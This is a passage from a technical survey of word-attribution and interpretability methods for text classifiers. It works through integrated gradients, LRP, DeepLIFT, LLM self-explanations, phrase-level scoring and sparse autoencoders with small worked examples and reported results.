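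For text, a word's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers in its vector. In the example, the path raises both words from 0 to 1 together. The gradient for "good" is 1.5 during the first half, when the detecting unit is off, and −1.5 during the second half, when it is on. This gradient averages 0, and the gradient for "not" averages −1.7. Integrated gradients are complete, like Shapley values, and the two methods give exactly the same scores here. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps, often 20 or more, each requiring one gradient calculation.

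The score depends on the baseline because it describes the difference between this input and the baseline. Suppose the path starts at 0.5 for each word, as it might with an average word vector instead of zeros. The detecting unit is then active along the whole path. "Good" gets −0.75 and "not" gets −1.6, which add up to the difference between the input's logit of −1.7 and the baseline's logit of 0.65. "Good" was neutral before and now counts as evidence for the negative label, although the text and the classifier are the same. Most points on the path are also unlike anything the model was trained on, since there is no word halfway between the zero vector and "good".

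### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit at the output and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then divides their shares among the units of the layer before, until it reaches the words. A basic version of the rule gives each input a share in proportion to what it added to the unit:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj} + b_j}\, R_j$$

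$R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ received from the layer above, $a_i$ is the activation of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them and $b_j$ is the unit's bias. In practice, a small number added to the denominator prevents division by values near zero.

In the example, "good" and "not" each add 1 to the detecting unit, the bias subtracts 1, and the unit adds −3 to the logit. Each word therefore gets a score of −3 from the unit, and the bias gets +3. With the words' direct effects included, "good" scores −1.5 and "not" scores −3.2, and the scores sum to −1.7 only if the bias's +3 is included. Cheng and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they divided a filter's bias among words.

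DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it passes back differences from a reference input. Compared with an empty text, the two words together raise the detecting unit's input by 2, from −1 to 1, and its output by 1. Each word accounts for half of this change, so it gets half of −3. The results are 0 for "good" and −1.7 for "not". DeepLIFT needs one forward pass for the reference, one for the text and one pass back, so it takes much less computation than integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey explain that this version of the rule approaches integrated gradients when the differences are small, and that LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases.

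| Method | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −1.5 | −3.2 |
| LIME, all versions of the text weighted equally | 0 | −1.7 |
| Shapley values | 0 | −1.7 |
| Gradient times input | −1.5 | −3.2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0 | −1.7 |
| Integrated gradients from 0.5 | −0.75 | −1.6 |
| LRP, with +3 left for the bias | −1.5 | −3.2 |
| DeepLIFT, compared with an empty text | 0 | −1.7 |

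No method gives "good" the positive score most readers would expect, because this classifier treats "good" as positive only when "not" is absent.

Transformers complicate LRP because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text, and the basic rule does not cover how to split a product's score between its factors. Developers have to choose additional rules, and the choice has large effects. Han and colleagues tested three versions of LRP on a BERT classifier for Amazon reviews by removing the highest-scored tokens first and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A version that goes through the full network scored 0.24 (higher is better), while a version restricted to part of the network and a version designed for transformers both scored 0.46.

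### Contrasting activations

Contrast-CAT is a recent method for transformer text classifiers. It is based on the same image method as Grad-CAM-Text, which multiplies each activation by its gradient. Han and colleagues argue that activations also contain information unrelated to the class, and multiplying by gradients doesn't remove all of it. In the review "It is very slow.", AttCAT, an earlier method of this kind, failed to identify "slow" as important for the negative label.

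Contrast-CAT therefore subtracts the activations of a reference text to which the classifier gives almost no probability of the class in question, less than 0.001. For token $i$ and class $c$, the score is

$$I_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \hat{\alpha}_i^{\ell} \sum_j \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_{ij}^{\ell}} \left( A_{ij}^{\ell} - R_{ij}^{\ell} \right)$$

Here, $A_{ij}^{\ell}$ is activation $j$ of the token at layer $\ell$, $R_{ij}^{\ell}$ is the corresponding activation in the reference text, and $\hat{\alpha}_i^{\ell}$ is the average attention to the token. The score estimates how much the differences between the token's activations and those in the reference text support the class. The method repeats the calculation with 30 references, discards the lists of scores that perform poorly in a deletion test, and averages the rest.

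On four collections of reviews, Contrast-CAT outperformed all 11 methods in the main comparison. It scored 0.70 on Amazon reviews, against 0.56 for the next best method, and 0.74 on IMDB film reviews, against 0.64. Its score depends heavily on the choice of reference. With randomly chosen references, the score for Amazon reviews fell to 0.51, slightly below AttCAT's 0.53, and with references from the same class it fell to 0.14.

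These results probably overstate the advantage, because the method, unlike the others, selects its lists with a deletion test, and the evaluation is also a deletion test. The main comparison also left out LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. This could matter because *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that methods based on Shapley values did consistently well on text classification with transformers, followed by gradient methods, while scores from attention alone were notably weaker. As with attention weights, a score for position $i$ in a late layer is not quite a score for word $i$.

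Han and colleagues also checked whether each method ranks the tokens differently for different classes. For raw attention weights, the rank correlation between classes was 1.00 on all four datasets. This is inevitable because the calculation of attention weights doesn't involve a class. The weights therefore can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. The full version of LRP had a correlation of 0.73 on Amazon reviews, while for Contrast-CAT it was below 0.05.

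### Asking the model for its important words

When a language model does the classification, a user can ask it to return the important words along with the label. Some users also ask for a score for each word, or the smallest edit that would change the label. This takes one request and works with models whose weights and probabilities are hidden.

A model asked to list the words that led to its label produces the list in the same way as any other text, one token after another. No step measures how much the label depended on each word. If the list comes after the label, the model can produce words that would justify the label whether or not they led to it. If the list comes first, it becomes part of the text from which the model generates the label and may change the result. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that such self-explanations reflect genuine introspection,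 and it cites evidence that asking for explanations can make the predictions worse.

The words a model reports as its reasons can make as much medical sense as calculated ones, but this doesn't show whether the model used them. Delaunay had a general language model sort medical notes by urgency and name the words behind each decision. About 53% of the named words came from the sentences with the decisive symptoms, compared with between 48% and 57% of the words that Shapley methods picked out in four other models.

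*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures which concepts in a question most affect a model's answer and checks whether they are the ones its explanation mentions. With three language models and two sets of questions, it found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful, and it warns that such explanations can make users overconfident. The models were answering questions rather than labeling documents, but the same test would work for a classifier.

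However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that self-explanations help predict what a model will do. This is compatible with the negative findings, because an explanation can contain useful information about a model's general behaviour and still name the wrong words for a particular text. The negative findings seem more relevant to explaining a single decision.

One way to check an explanation is to delete the words it names and run the model again. *From Plausible to Actionable* objects that a language model may give different outputs, and different explanations, for identical inputs, so a label that changes after a deletion may have changed by chance. This objection is weaker when the model's probabilities are available and the runs are repeatable. Delaunay got identical outputs, to the last digit, from repeated requests to models on a local computer. With a hosted model,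 one could repeat each request and compare how often each label appears before and after the deletion.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compares two kinds of self-explanation from models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. It checks whether the edits a model proposes for changing the answer affect the features the model scored highly. It also asks models to state the formula behind their scores, but these formulas are self-reports too and need the same checks as the scores. Agreement between a model's scores and its edits is better evidence, though two plausible explanations can agree without describing how the model decided.

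Developers could also train models to report more accurately which words influenced their decisions. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to name the word that an attribution method ranks as most influential. The paper calls these training examples pseudo-faithful because nobody knows the truly faithful answer. A model trained this way would at best reproduce the attribution method's list of influential words, including its mistakes, but it could do so in a single request.

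### How often the lists disagree

In Delaunay's paper, one medical note describes a patient who "has been seizing continuously for over five minutes" and has cold, clammy skin. A relative "insists that the patient be seen first", which a triage decision should ignore. The model gave a probability of 0.968 that the patient needed immediate care. This table shows the scores of five words:

| Word | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
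|---|---|---|---|
| seizing | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| emergency | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| clammy | not in top five | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| continuously | not in top five | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| insists | not in top five | −0.01 | 0.05 |

All three methods rank "seizing" first, but the score of "emergency", from the phrase "emergency department", varies by a factor of seven. For "insists", LIME and KernelSHAP give scores with opposite signs. A developer who wants to know whether the relative's demand influenced the model would get a different answer from each, although both scores are small enough to be sampling error.

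In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured such disagreements by applying LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to a recurrent network that sorted news texts by topic. For each pair of methods, they compared the 11 highest-scored words, about a quarter of an average text. Two closely related methods, the plain gradient and gradient times input, shared 61% of these words. For most pairs, fewer than 10% of the words were in both lists at the same rank.

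That last figure overstates the disagreement. If two lists are identical except that one has an extra word at the top, every other word moves down a place and the agreement in rank is zero. Correlations over all words show less extreme disagreement, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and the others. Some of KernelSHAP's disagreement may come from sampling, though Krishna and colleagues used more samples than earlier work had recommended. Disagreement was greater for text than for tables with a few columns, perhaps because text has more features to rank.

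Their network was not a transformer, and newer results are hard to compare with theirs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 among SHAP, integrated gradients and a second gradient method. The two gradient methods agreed strongly with each other but only moderately with SHAP. However, the paper scored learned features inside a language model instead of words.

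Most data scientists have no good way to choose between conflicting lists. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 of them, and 21 had often encountered disagreements. In a separate study with pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to resolve the conflict. It would be better to choose a method based on the question. If a developer wants to know what happens when one word is removed, leave-one-out measures exactly that, and its result isn't wrong just because the Shapley value differs. Shapley values are more informative when the evidence is redundant. But two methods meant to measure the same thing should agree, and if they don't, using more samples or a different baseline may show why.

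### What the impossibility proofs rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of these scores can be useless for predicting how a model responds to a change. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, for a model with no interactions between features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own part of the model.

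The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness fixes the score as the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. If those outputs are 2 and 1, the score is +1 whether the output is rising or falling at the input, because the difference from a distant baseline doesn't determine the slope. For more features, Bilodeau and colleagues show that if a class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks normally are, it contains a model that combines any desired score with any behaviour near the input.

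They express the result in terms of a test. A user looks only at the score and decides whether the model has one behaviour or another, for example whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output. Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case probabilities of a correct decision for the two kinds of model, and the theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Random guessing does equally well in the worst case, but the methods might do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five datasets of tables and three of images, but not on text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images.

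The theorem only concerns what users can infer from complete and linear scores, so it does not rule out all attribution. Sarpong and Commey summarise it more broadly, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. All the methods give the right answer for linear models, and gradients reliably answer questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, one can run the model on the changed inputs and check the results. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and answering it this way, although this can take a lot of computation. In their example with ten pixels, checking whether the model responds to small changes takes about 20,000 runs.

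Text is easier to test than images in one respect, because a pixel can change by any amount but a word is either present or absent. Testing the deletion of each word in a 200-word review takes only 201 runs. The formal proof assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values, which does not obviously cover words that are only present or absent. Even so, a score of zero still doesn't mean that a word made no difference. "Good" has a Shapley value of 0 in "not good", yet deleting it would raise the logit by 1.5. People can also train models to produce misleading attributions while keeping their predictions almost the same.

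*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which arises when features are correlated. If two features carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A complete ranking of features therefore cannot be both faithful to each model and stable across models. A ranking can still be faithful to one particular classifier, but it may no longer apply after retraining.

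The paper also looked for this instability in language models, using attention weights as scores. The ranking of "extremely" and "poor" varied between versions of the model like a coin toss. When the versions came from additional training, 14.5% of adjacent token pairs were unstable. The paper calls this preliminary evidence because the proof does not cover attention weights. For phrases like "extremely poor", the ranking of the two words may not be worth reporting. A single score for the whole phrase would avoid the problem.

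## How do word scores become scores for ngrams?

Most methods that work on transformers give each word its own score, but developers often also want scores for phrases. The simplest rule is to add up the scores of the words in each ngram. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did this with LRP and DeepLIFT. They scored every sequence of two, three or four words in the text and listed those with the highest sums as evidence and those with the lowest as counter-evidence.

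This rule is exact when each word affects the logit independently of the others, as in a linear classifier over single words. Otherwise the results can be odd. For the review of kitchen tongs that the network narrowly classified as positive, the LRP sums put "not what I wanted" among the top three pieces of evidence, although Grad-CAM-Text listed it as counter-evidence. LRP had ranked "not" among the three strongest words for positive, and its high score raised the sum for the phrase.

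### When words act jointly

Suppose an invented classifier, slightly different from the earlier one, gives these logits for the positive class:

| Words present | Logit |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not" and "good" | −1.5 |

"Good" raises the logit by 2 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if "not" is already there, so its Shapley value, the average over both orders, is 0.5. "Not" lowers the logit by 0.5 if it is added first and by 3.5 if it is added second, so its value is −2.0. The two values add up to −1.5, the correct logit for the phrase. But "good" looks like positive evidence inside a negative phrase, and the list doesn't show that the phrase is negative only because the two words occur together, since their separate effects would add up to +1.5.

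The missing quantity is the interaction term, the part of the logit that neither word produces alone:

$$I = v(\text{not good}) - v(\text{good}) - v(\text{not}) + v(\text{empty}) = -1.5 - 2 + 0.5 + 0 = -3.0$$

The logit is therefore 2 − 0.5 − 3.0 = −1.5. Shapley values give each word half of the interaction, so the score for "good" falls from 2 to 0.5 and the score for "not" falls from −0.5 to −2.0. A reader can't recover the interaction from these scores, because a classifier without any interaction, in which "good" adds 0.5 and "not" subtracts 2.0, would produce the same two. Leave-one-out adds the whole interaction to each word's score. Its scores are −1.0 and −3.5, which sum to −4.5, three times the effect of removing both words.

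Even with Shapley values, the sum for an ngram is wrong if an interaction crosses the ngram's edge. Take "not a good film", and suppose "a" and "film" have no effect. The Shapley values for "good film" sum to 0.5. On its own, however, "good film" has a logit of 2, and in this text its presence lowers the logit by 1. The sum is halfway between the two. More generally, if words interact only in pairs, and $I_{ij}$ is the interaction between words $i$ and $j$, the sum for an ngram $S$ is

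$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = v(S) - v(\text{empty}) + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in S,\; j \notin S} I_{ij}$$

The last term is zero if the ngram contains every word that its own words interact with. "Not a good film" meets this condition, but "good film" doesn't, because it leaves out "not".

### Scoring a phrase directly

Instead of adding word scores, one can delete the whole phrase at once or give the classifier only the phrase. Deleting "good film" gives a score of −1.0, which measures the phrase's effect in this text. Running the classifier on "good film" alone gives 2, which measures the effect the phrase would have without the rest of the text.

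Contextual decomposition is meant to give something close to the second number while keeping the phrase in its text. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced it for LSTMs, recurrent networks that control their memory by multiplying internal values. For a chosen phrase, the method splits every internal value into $\beta$, which comes only from the phrase, and $\gamma$, which includes everything that involves other words.

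Multiplications are where words interact. If one value is 2, of which the phrase supplies 1.5, and another is 3, of which the phrase supplies 2, their product is 6. The phrase gets 1.5 × 2 = 3, and the other 3 goes to $\gamma$ because it involves words outside the phrase. For a non-linear function $\sigma$, the method averages the change that $\beta$ makes with and without the rest of the text. Leaving out the bias, the rule is

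$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\beta + \gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\beta) - \sigma(0)\right]$$

The output weights then convert the final $\beta$ into a score for the phrase.

Murdoch and colleagues give the example "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review. "Favorite" is a strongly positive word, but the older methods scored it as neutral or highly negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. They then collected film reviews in which, according to human labels, a third to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. They measured how well each method separated the scores of positive and negative phrases, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, adding up gradient scores 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and adding up integrated gradients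 0.33. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score.

Integrated gradients is probably better than this result suggests. A positive phrase in a negative review may really have lowered the logit, as "good film" did after "not". The test favors methods that isolate the phrase from its context, and it assumes that the network treats phrases as human annotators do.

The method also produces interaction terms. To calculate them for negation, Murdoch and colleagues subtracted the scores of the negation word and the negated phrase from the score of the two together, as in the calculation for "not good". Negated negative phrases like "isn't a bad film" got clearly different interactions from negated positive phrases like "isn't very interesting". With leave-one-out, the interactions for the two groups overlapped around zero.

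Although $\beta$ and $\gamma$ always add up to the logit, the division between them is partly a convention. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) describes this division as an approximation that can't compute a word's exact impact. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, raise the more specific problem that the phrase's score still depends on the words around it. In the earlier "not good" example, "good" alone doesn't activate the hidden unit and scores 1.5. When "not" is present, the rule gives "good" half of the unit's activation, and its score drops to 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.

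Jin and colleagues want the score of a phrase to be the same in every context, so that any change after joining two phrases must come from their combination. Their Sampling and Occlusion method replaces the ten words around the phrase with words from a language model, and does this 20 times. Each time, it measures how much the class score $s$ changes when padding replaces the phrase $p$, and it averages the results:

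$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ s(\mathbf{c}_k, p) - s(\mathbf{c}_k, \text{padding}) \right]$$

Here $\mathbf{c}_k$ is the text with the $k$-th sample of surrounding words. On film reviews classified by BERT, these scores had a correlation of 0.66 with human sentiment ratings of the phrases, compared with 0.31 for contextual decomposition. But GradSHAP, an additive method related to integrated gradients, reached 0.60. On an LSTM, Sampling and Occlusion reached 0.56, as did feeding the model only the phrase, and GradSHAP reached 0.54. So additive scores may be adequate for most phrases, with serious errors limited to cases like negation.

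The correlations measure agreement with people, not faithfulness. Averaging over contexts also makes the scores less specific to a single prediction. In "not good", the score of "good" would be close to its usual positive value, although the word had no such effect in this text. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is in this sense a global explanation. They argue that it still helps explain single predictions when a display shows how the scores change as phrases combine.

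### Building phrases by merging or splitting

A text of 20 words contains 210 contiguous sequences, counting single words, which is too many to show. A hierarchical explanation shows a few of them, arranged in a tree. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) builds the tree from single words up, using a method called agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). ACD scores each word, extends the best candidates by one neighbouring word, and ranks the longer phrases by how much the extension changed the score. It continues until the tree covers the whole text. For "not very good", ACD first joins "very" and "good" into a very positive phrase, then adds "not", which makes the phrase negative.

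Singh and colleagues used a tree to diagnose an LSTM that had wrongly labelled a review positive. The network had correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The error appeared only when the two phrases were joined, so a list of word scores would not have located it. But such a diagnosis depends on accurate phrase scores, and in Jin and colleagues' comparison, ACD scores for an LSTM had a correlation of only 0.19 with human ratings.

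*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, a top-down method that starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts it where the interaction between the two resulting pieces is weakest. HEDGE measures the interaction with the same four-term difference as in the "not good" example, averaged over versions of the text with and without neighbouring pieces. To score a piece, it gives the classifier that piece alone and subtracts the highest output for any other class from the output for the predicted class.

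An LSTM classified "a waste of good performance" as negative. HEDGE picked out "waste of good" partway down the tree, while a bottom-up version joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step. Chen and colleagues explain that the bottom-up version starts by merging many small pieces, whose interactions are harder to estimate, and that the early errors accumulate.

HEDGE's formula splits a text where the interaction is lowest, counting negative values as lower than zero. In a text labelled positive, "not" and "good" interact strongly against the label, which gives a negative value, so the formula would split them early although they belong together. Using the absolute value would avoid this.

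To test whether the words in HEDGE's top phrase acted together, Chen and colleagues moved them to random positions in the text. On short film reviews, this lowered BERT's probability for the predicted label by 0.124 on average. The drop was 0.020 for an LSTM and 0.016 for a convolutional network. With ACD's phrases instead of HEDGE's, the LSTM's drop was 0.015. The small effect on the convolutional network fits Madasu and Rao's finding that such networks lose little accuracy when the word order is random. BERT seems to use word combinations much more, though part of its drop may come from the broken grammar.

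Neither tree can join words that are far apart without including everything between them. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) removes this restriction by merging whichever two groups of words interact most strongly. *PE* (2024) also builds its trees from non-adjacent words, because contiguous phrases can miss long-range dependencies. The resulting groups are no longer ngrams, so a display would have to show them as linked fragments.

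### Linking two parts of the input

Words that are far apart matter most when a classifier compares two texts, for example to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. If one text is "Two women are running" and the other is "Two men are walking", the label "contradiction" depends on the pairs "women"/"men" and "running"/"walking". An ngram from one sentence can't contain both words of either pair.

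To extract such links, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, first build a network of words in which the strength of each connection is the interaction between the two words. The Louvain community detection algorithm then finds groups of strongly connected words, which the method turns into pairs of phrases. In a fact-checking example from Sun, one pair is "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County". A method limited to word pairs might return "USA" and "California", which is harder to follow.

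To study these links, Ray Choudhury and colleagues had three people annotate each of 7,071 pairs of texts. Six fine-tuned models relied on the links that people had marked, especially those with high agreement. But they report only modest success for the automatic method, and its phrases don't always match grammatical units. Sun later compared lists of single words, word pairs and phrase pairs. Phrase pairs did best on most measures, but there was a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and comprehensiveness, which is how much removing the listed items lowers the predicted probability.

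### Learning a mask over the text

Another approach trains a second network to mark continuous stretches of the input. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2026) adapts this idea from image classification. Its second network, the Explainer, gives every token a value between 0 and 1 for each class. Multiplying the token's vector by this value shortens the vector without changing its direction, so the classifier receives a weaker version of the same token. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

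The training objective has four parts. The classifier should still predict the correct class with the mask applied, and it should be as uncertain as possible with the mask inverted. The third part limits how much of the input the mask keeps. The fourth penalises differences between neighbouring mask values to favour unbroken stretches of text, much like Lei and colleagues' penalty on switching between kept and discarded words.

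Berman and colleagues tested the method on DNA instead of ordinary text. Each sequence had about 250 six-letter tokens, and a transformer classified the organism at three taxonomic levels, from four superkingdoms to 1,878 genera. The table shows accuracy averaged over the classes.

| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
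| With the mask | 98.4% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| With the inverted mask | 46.7% | 28.2% | 5.7% |
| With the mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |
| Kept stretches, classified separately | 70.0% | 49.9% | 36.3% |

The mask clearly separates more useful tokens from less useful ones. But rounding the mask to make a plain highlight loses much of the accuracy, so the classifier must also have been using tokens that the original mask had only weakened. The highlights were also too long to explain much. The average sequence had 3.35 kept stretches of about 51 tokens each, and two thirds of the mask values were above 0.5, so a highlight would cover two thirds of a review.

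Berman and colleagues also trained the Explainer on the correct classes instead of the classifier's predictions, so the masks may not explain the classifier's mistakes. If the test used the mask for the correct class, the shape of the mask could itself have helped reveal that class.

The method is faster than LIME on large collections. LIME took 26 seconds to explain one sequence at one level. Training the Explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes, but the trained Explainer then produced masks for 103,638 sequences in 20 minutes. LIME could have explained about 2,200 sequences at one level in the time it took to train the Explainer. Berman and colleagues leave natural-language text for future work, so we don't yet know whether the masks would follow readable phrases.

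### Choosing the length

Adding word scores tends to favour long ngrams. If three neighbouring words score 0.1, 2.0 and 0.1, the three-word ngram gets the highest sum, although the outer words contribute almost nothing. Dividing the sum by the number of words always favours the single strongest word instead.

The phrases that Singh and colleagues extracted show the problems with very short and very long phrases. One of the most negative single words was "sleep", which makes little sense without its context (presumably something like "put me to sleep"). One of the most positive eight-token phrases was "presents it with an unforgettable visual panache.", in which the first four words probably contribute little. Chen and colleagues found that both HEDGE and ACD could select very long phrases, so they showed people phrases of at most five words.

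A more principled rule is to extend a phrase only while each new word noticeably changes the phrase's score. This works for "not good", but if we extend "good" to the left in "not in any way good", we might stop before reaching "not", because "way", "any" and "in" change the score little. It seems better to score phrases of several lengths and choose the shortest one whose score is close to those of the longer phrases that contain it.

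People disagree about where a phrase should end. In one of Ray Choudhury and colleagues' two datasets, all three annotators marked exactly the same phrases in only about a quarter of the longer links. When one shared word on each side counted as a match, they agreed on about two thirds. A method that finds the right place but differs from a human annotation by a word or two is therefore not necessarily wrong.

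Another problem is that overlapping ngrams can repeat the same evidence. A word in the middle of a text belongs to three different 3-grams, so one strong word can put all three at the top of a list. The same words can also appear in both evidence and counter-evidence. For the review of the tongs, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's decision trees listed "imagined . The tips" as evidence and "'d imagined ." as counter-evidence.

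Grad-CAM-Text selects the highest-scoring ngram and skips any that overlap with it. This prevents repetition but can drop a useful neighbouring word. If it has already selected "very good", it skips "not very" and loses the negation. Merging the two into "not very good" keeps the negation, but the merged phrase needs a new score. Adding the two original scores would count "very" twice and leave out any interaction between "not" and "good".

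## Which internal activations can be listed for a transformer classifier?

The trace through a convolutional network lists filter activations as well as ngrams. A transformer's closest counterpart to a filter is a neuron, one of the thousands of units in the feed-forward part of each layer. The neurons with the highest activations on a text would be easy to list, but a reader could rarely tell what they stand for.

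### Why neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate strongly on several unrelated kinds of text. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected the passages with the highest activations for each neuron, had language models break the possible triggers into separate conditions, and grouped similar conditions. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 distinct meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models. These numbers depend on how finely the method separates meanings, but even with two meanings, a listed activation doesn't show which one applied to the text.

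A convolutional filter can have several meanings too, but unlike a transformer neuron, it has a winning ngram, which can be listed next to its activation to show which meaning applied.

Neurons may be better units to list than earlier comparisons suggested. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that preserves a behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B when every other unit is set to its average activation. The behaviour was choosing the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". About 200 neurons were almost enough, and the best alternative units needed about as many. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the output of the whole feed-forward block, which requires sets about 100 times as large. Even a short list may be hard to interpret, though, because someone would still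 have to work out what each of the 200 neurons does.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the neurons with units that are easier to name. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first one. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of $d$ activations for one token at one layer, the encoder and decoder compute

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W^{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}^{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W^{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}^{dec}$$

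The list $\mathbf{z}$ is usually several times as long as $\mathbf{h}$, but nearly all its values are zero. In one common design, $\sigma$ is ReLU and training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the activations in $\mathbf{z}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

Another design, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest values. Each column of $W^{dec}$ is a direction in the network's activations, called a feature. The decoder rebuilds $\mathbf{h}$ by adding up a few of these directions.

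A toy layer with two activations shows how this separates concepts that share units. Suppose the network represents sport as (1, 0), finance as (−0.5, 0.87) and war as (−0.5, −0.87), and a text about finance produces (−1, 1.74). On its own, the first activation, −1, could come from finance or war. An encoder that uses the three directions as its weights, without a bias, computes −1 for sport, 2.01 for finance and −1.01 for war. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves only finance, and the decoder rebuilds (−1.01, 1.75), close to the original activations.

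It works less well when concepts occur together. If finance and war are both present at strength 1, the activations are (−1, 0), but the encoder gives each concept a strength of only 0.5, so the decoder reconstructs (−0.5, 0).

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The SAE represents BERT's 768 activations per token at the chosen layer using a dictionary of 6,144 features, of which eight are active on any one token. One feature is active on sports statistics.

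### Training features for one classifier

An ordinary SAE has to rebuild everything in the activations, including much that doesn't affect the label. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) introduced ClassifSAE to concentrate the information relevant to the label in a small group of features. It uses the activations at only one position, where the model has gathered information about the whole text. This position is the marker before the first word in BERT, and the last token before the label in models that generate text.

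ClassifSAE starts as a TopK autoencoder with ten active features. A linear classifier $g$ trains together with it and receives only a chosen subset of the features, $\mathbf{z}_{class}$. Its task is to reproduce the language model's predicted label $\hat{y}$, even when that label is wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{class} = \text{CE}(g(\mathbf{z}_{class}), \hat{y})$$

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error. The classifier can succeed only if the subset contains the information that determines the label, so training moves that information into the subset. The remaining features help with reconstruction.

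Le Bail and colleagues noticed that some features were active on a very large share of the texts and that these features were strongly correlated with each other. They therefore added a penalty. For each feature $j$, let $I_j$ be the texts in a training batch with its highest activations, up to a fixed share of the batch. Every activation outside this group adds to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sparse} = \sum_j \sum_{i \notin I_j} |z_{ij}|$$

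In their experiments, the share was 10% and a batch contained 500 texts, so each feature could be active on 50 texts without a penalty. The full training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{SAE} + \mathcal{L}_{class} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{sparse}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{SAE}$ is the usual loss of a TopK autoencoder.

### Influence against coherence

Le Bail and colleagues tested ClassifSAE on seven models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama with eight billion. They used four datasets, covering news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. Each method extracted 20 features. The competitors included HI-Concept, an earlier method whose training directly rewards features that change the prediction when removed. The table gives the range over the seven models, after averaging over the datasets.

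| Measure | Plain SAE | ClassifSAE | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label after reconstruction | 89–98% | 96–98% | 98–99.7% |
| Label flips after removing an active feature | 2–16% | 10–18% | 7–34% |
| Coherence | 0.06–0.31 | 0.35–0.47 | 0.06–0.20 |
| Share of texts on which a feature is active | 18–45% | 8–10% | 39–62% |

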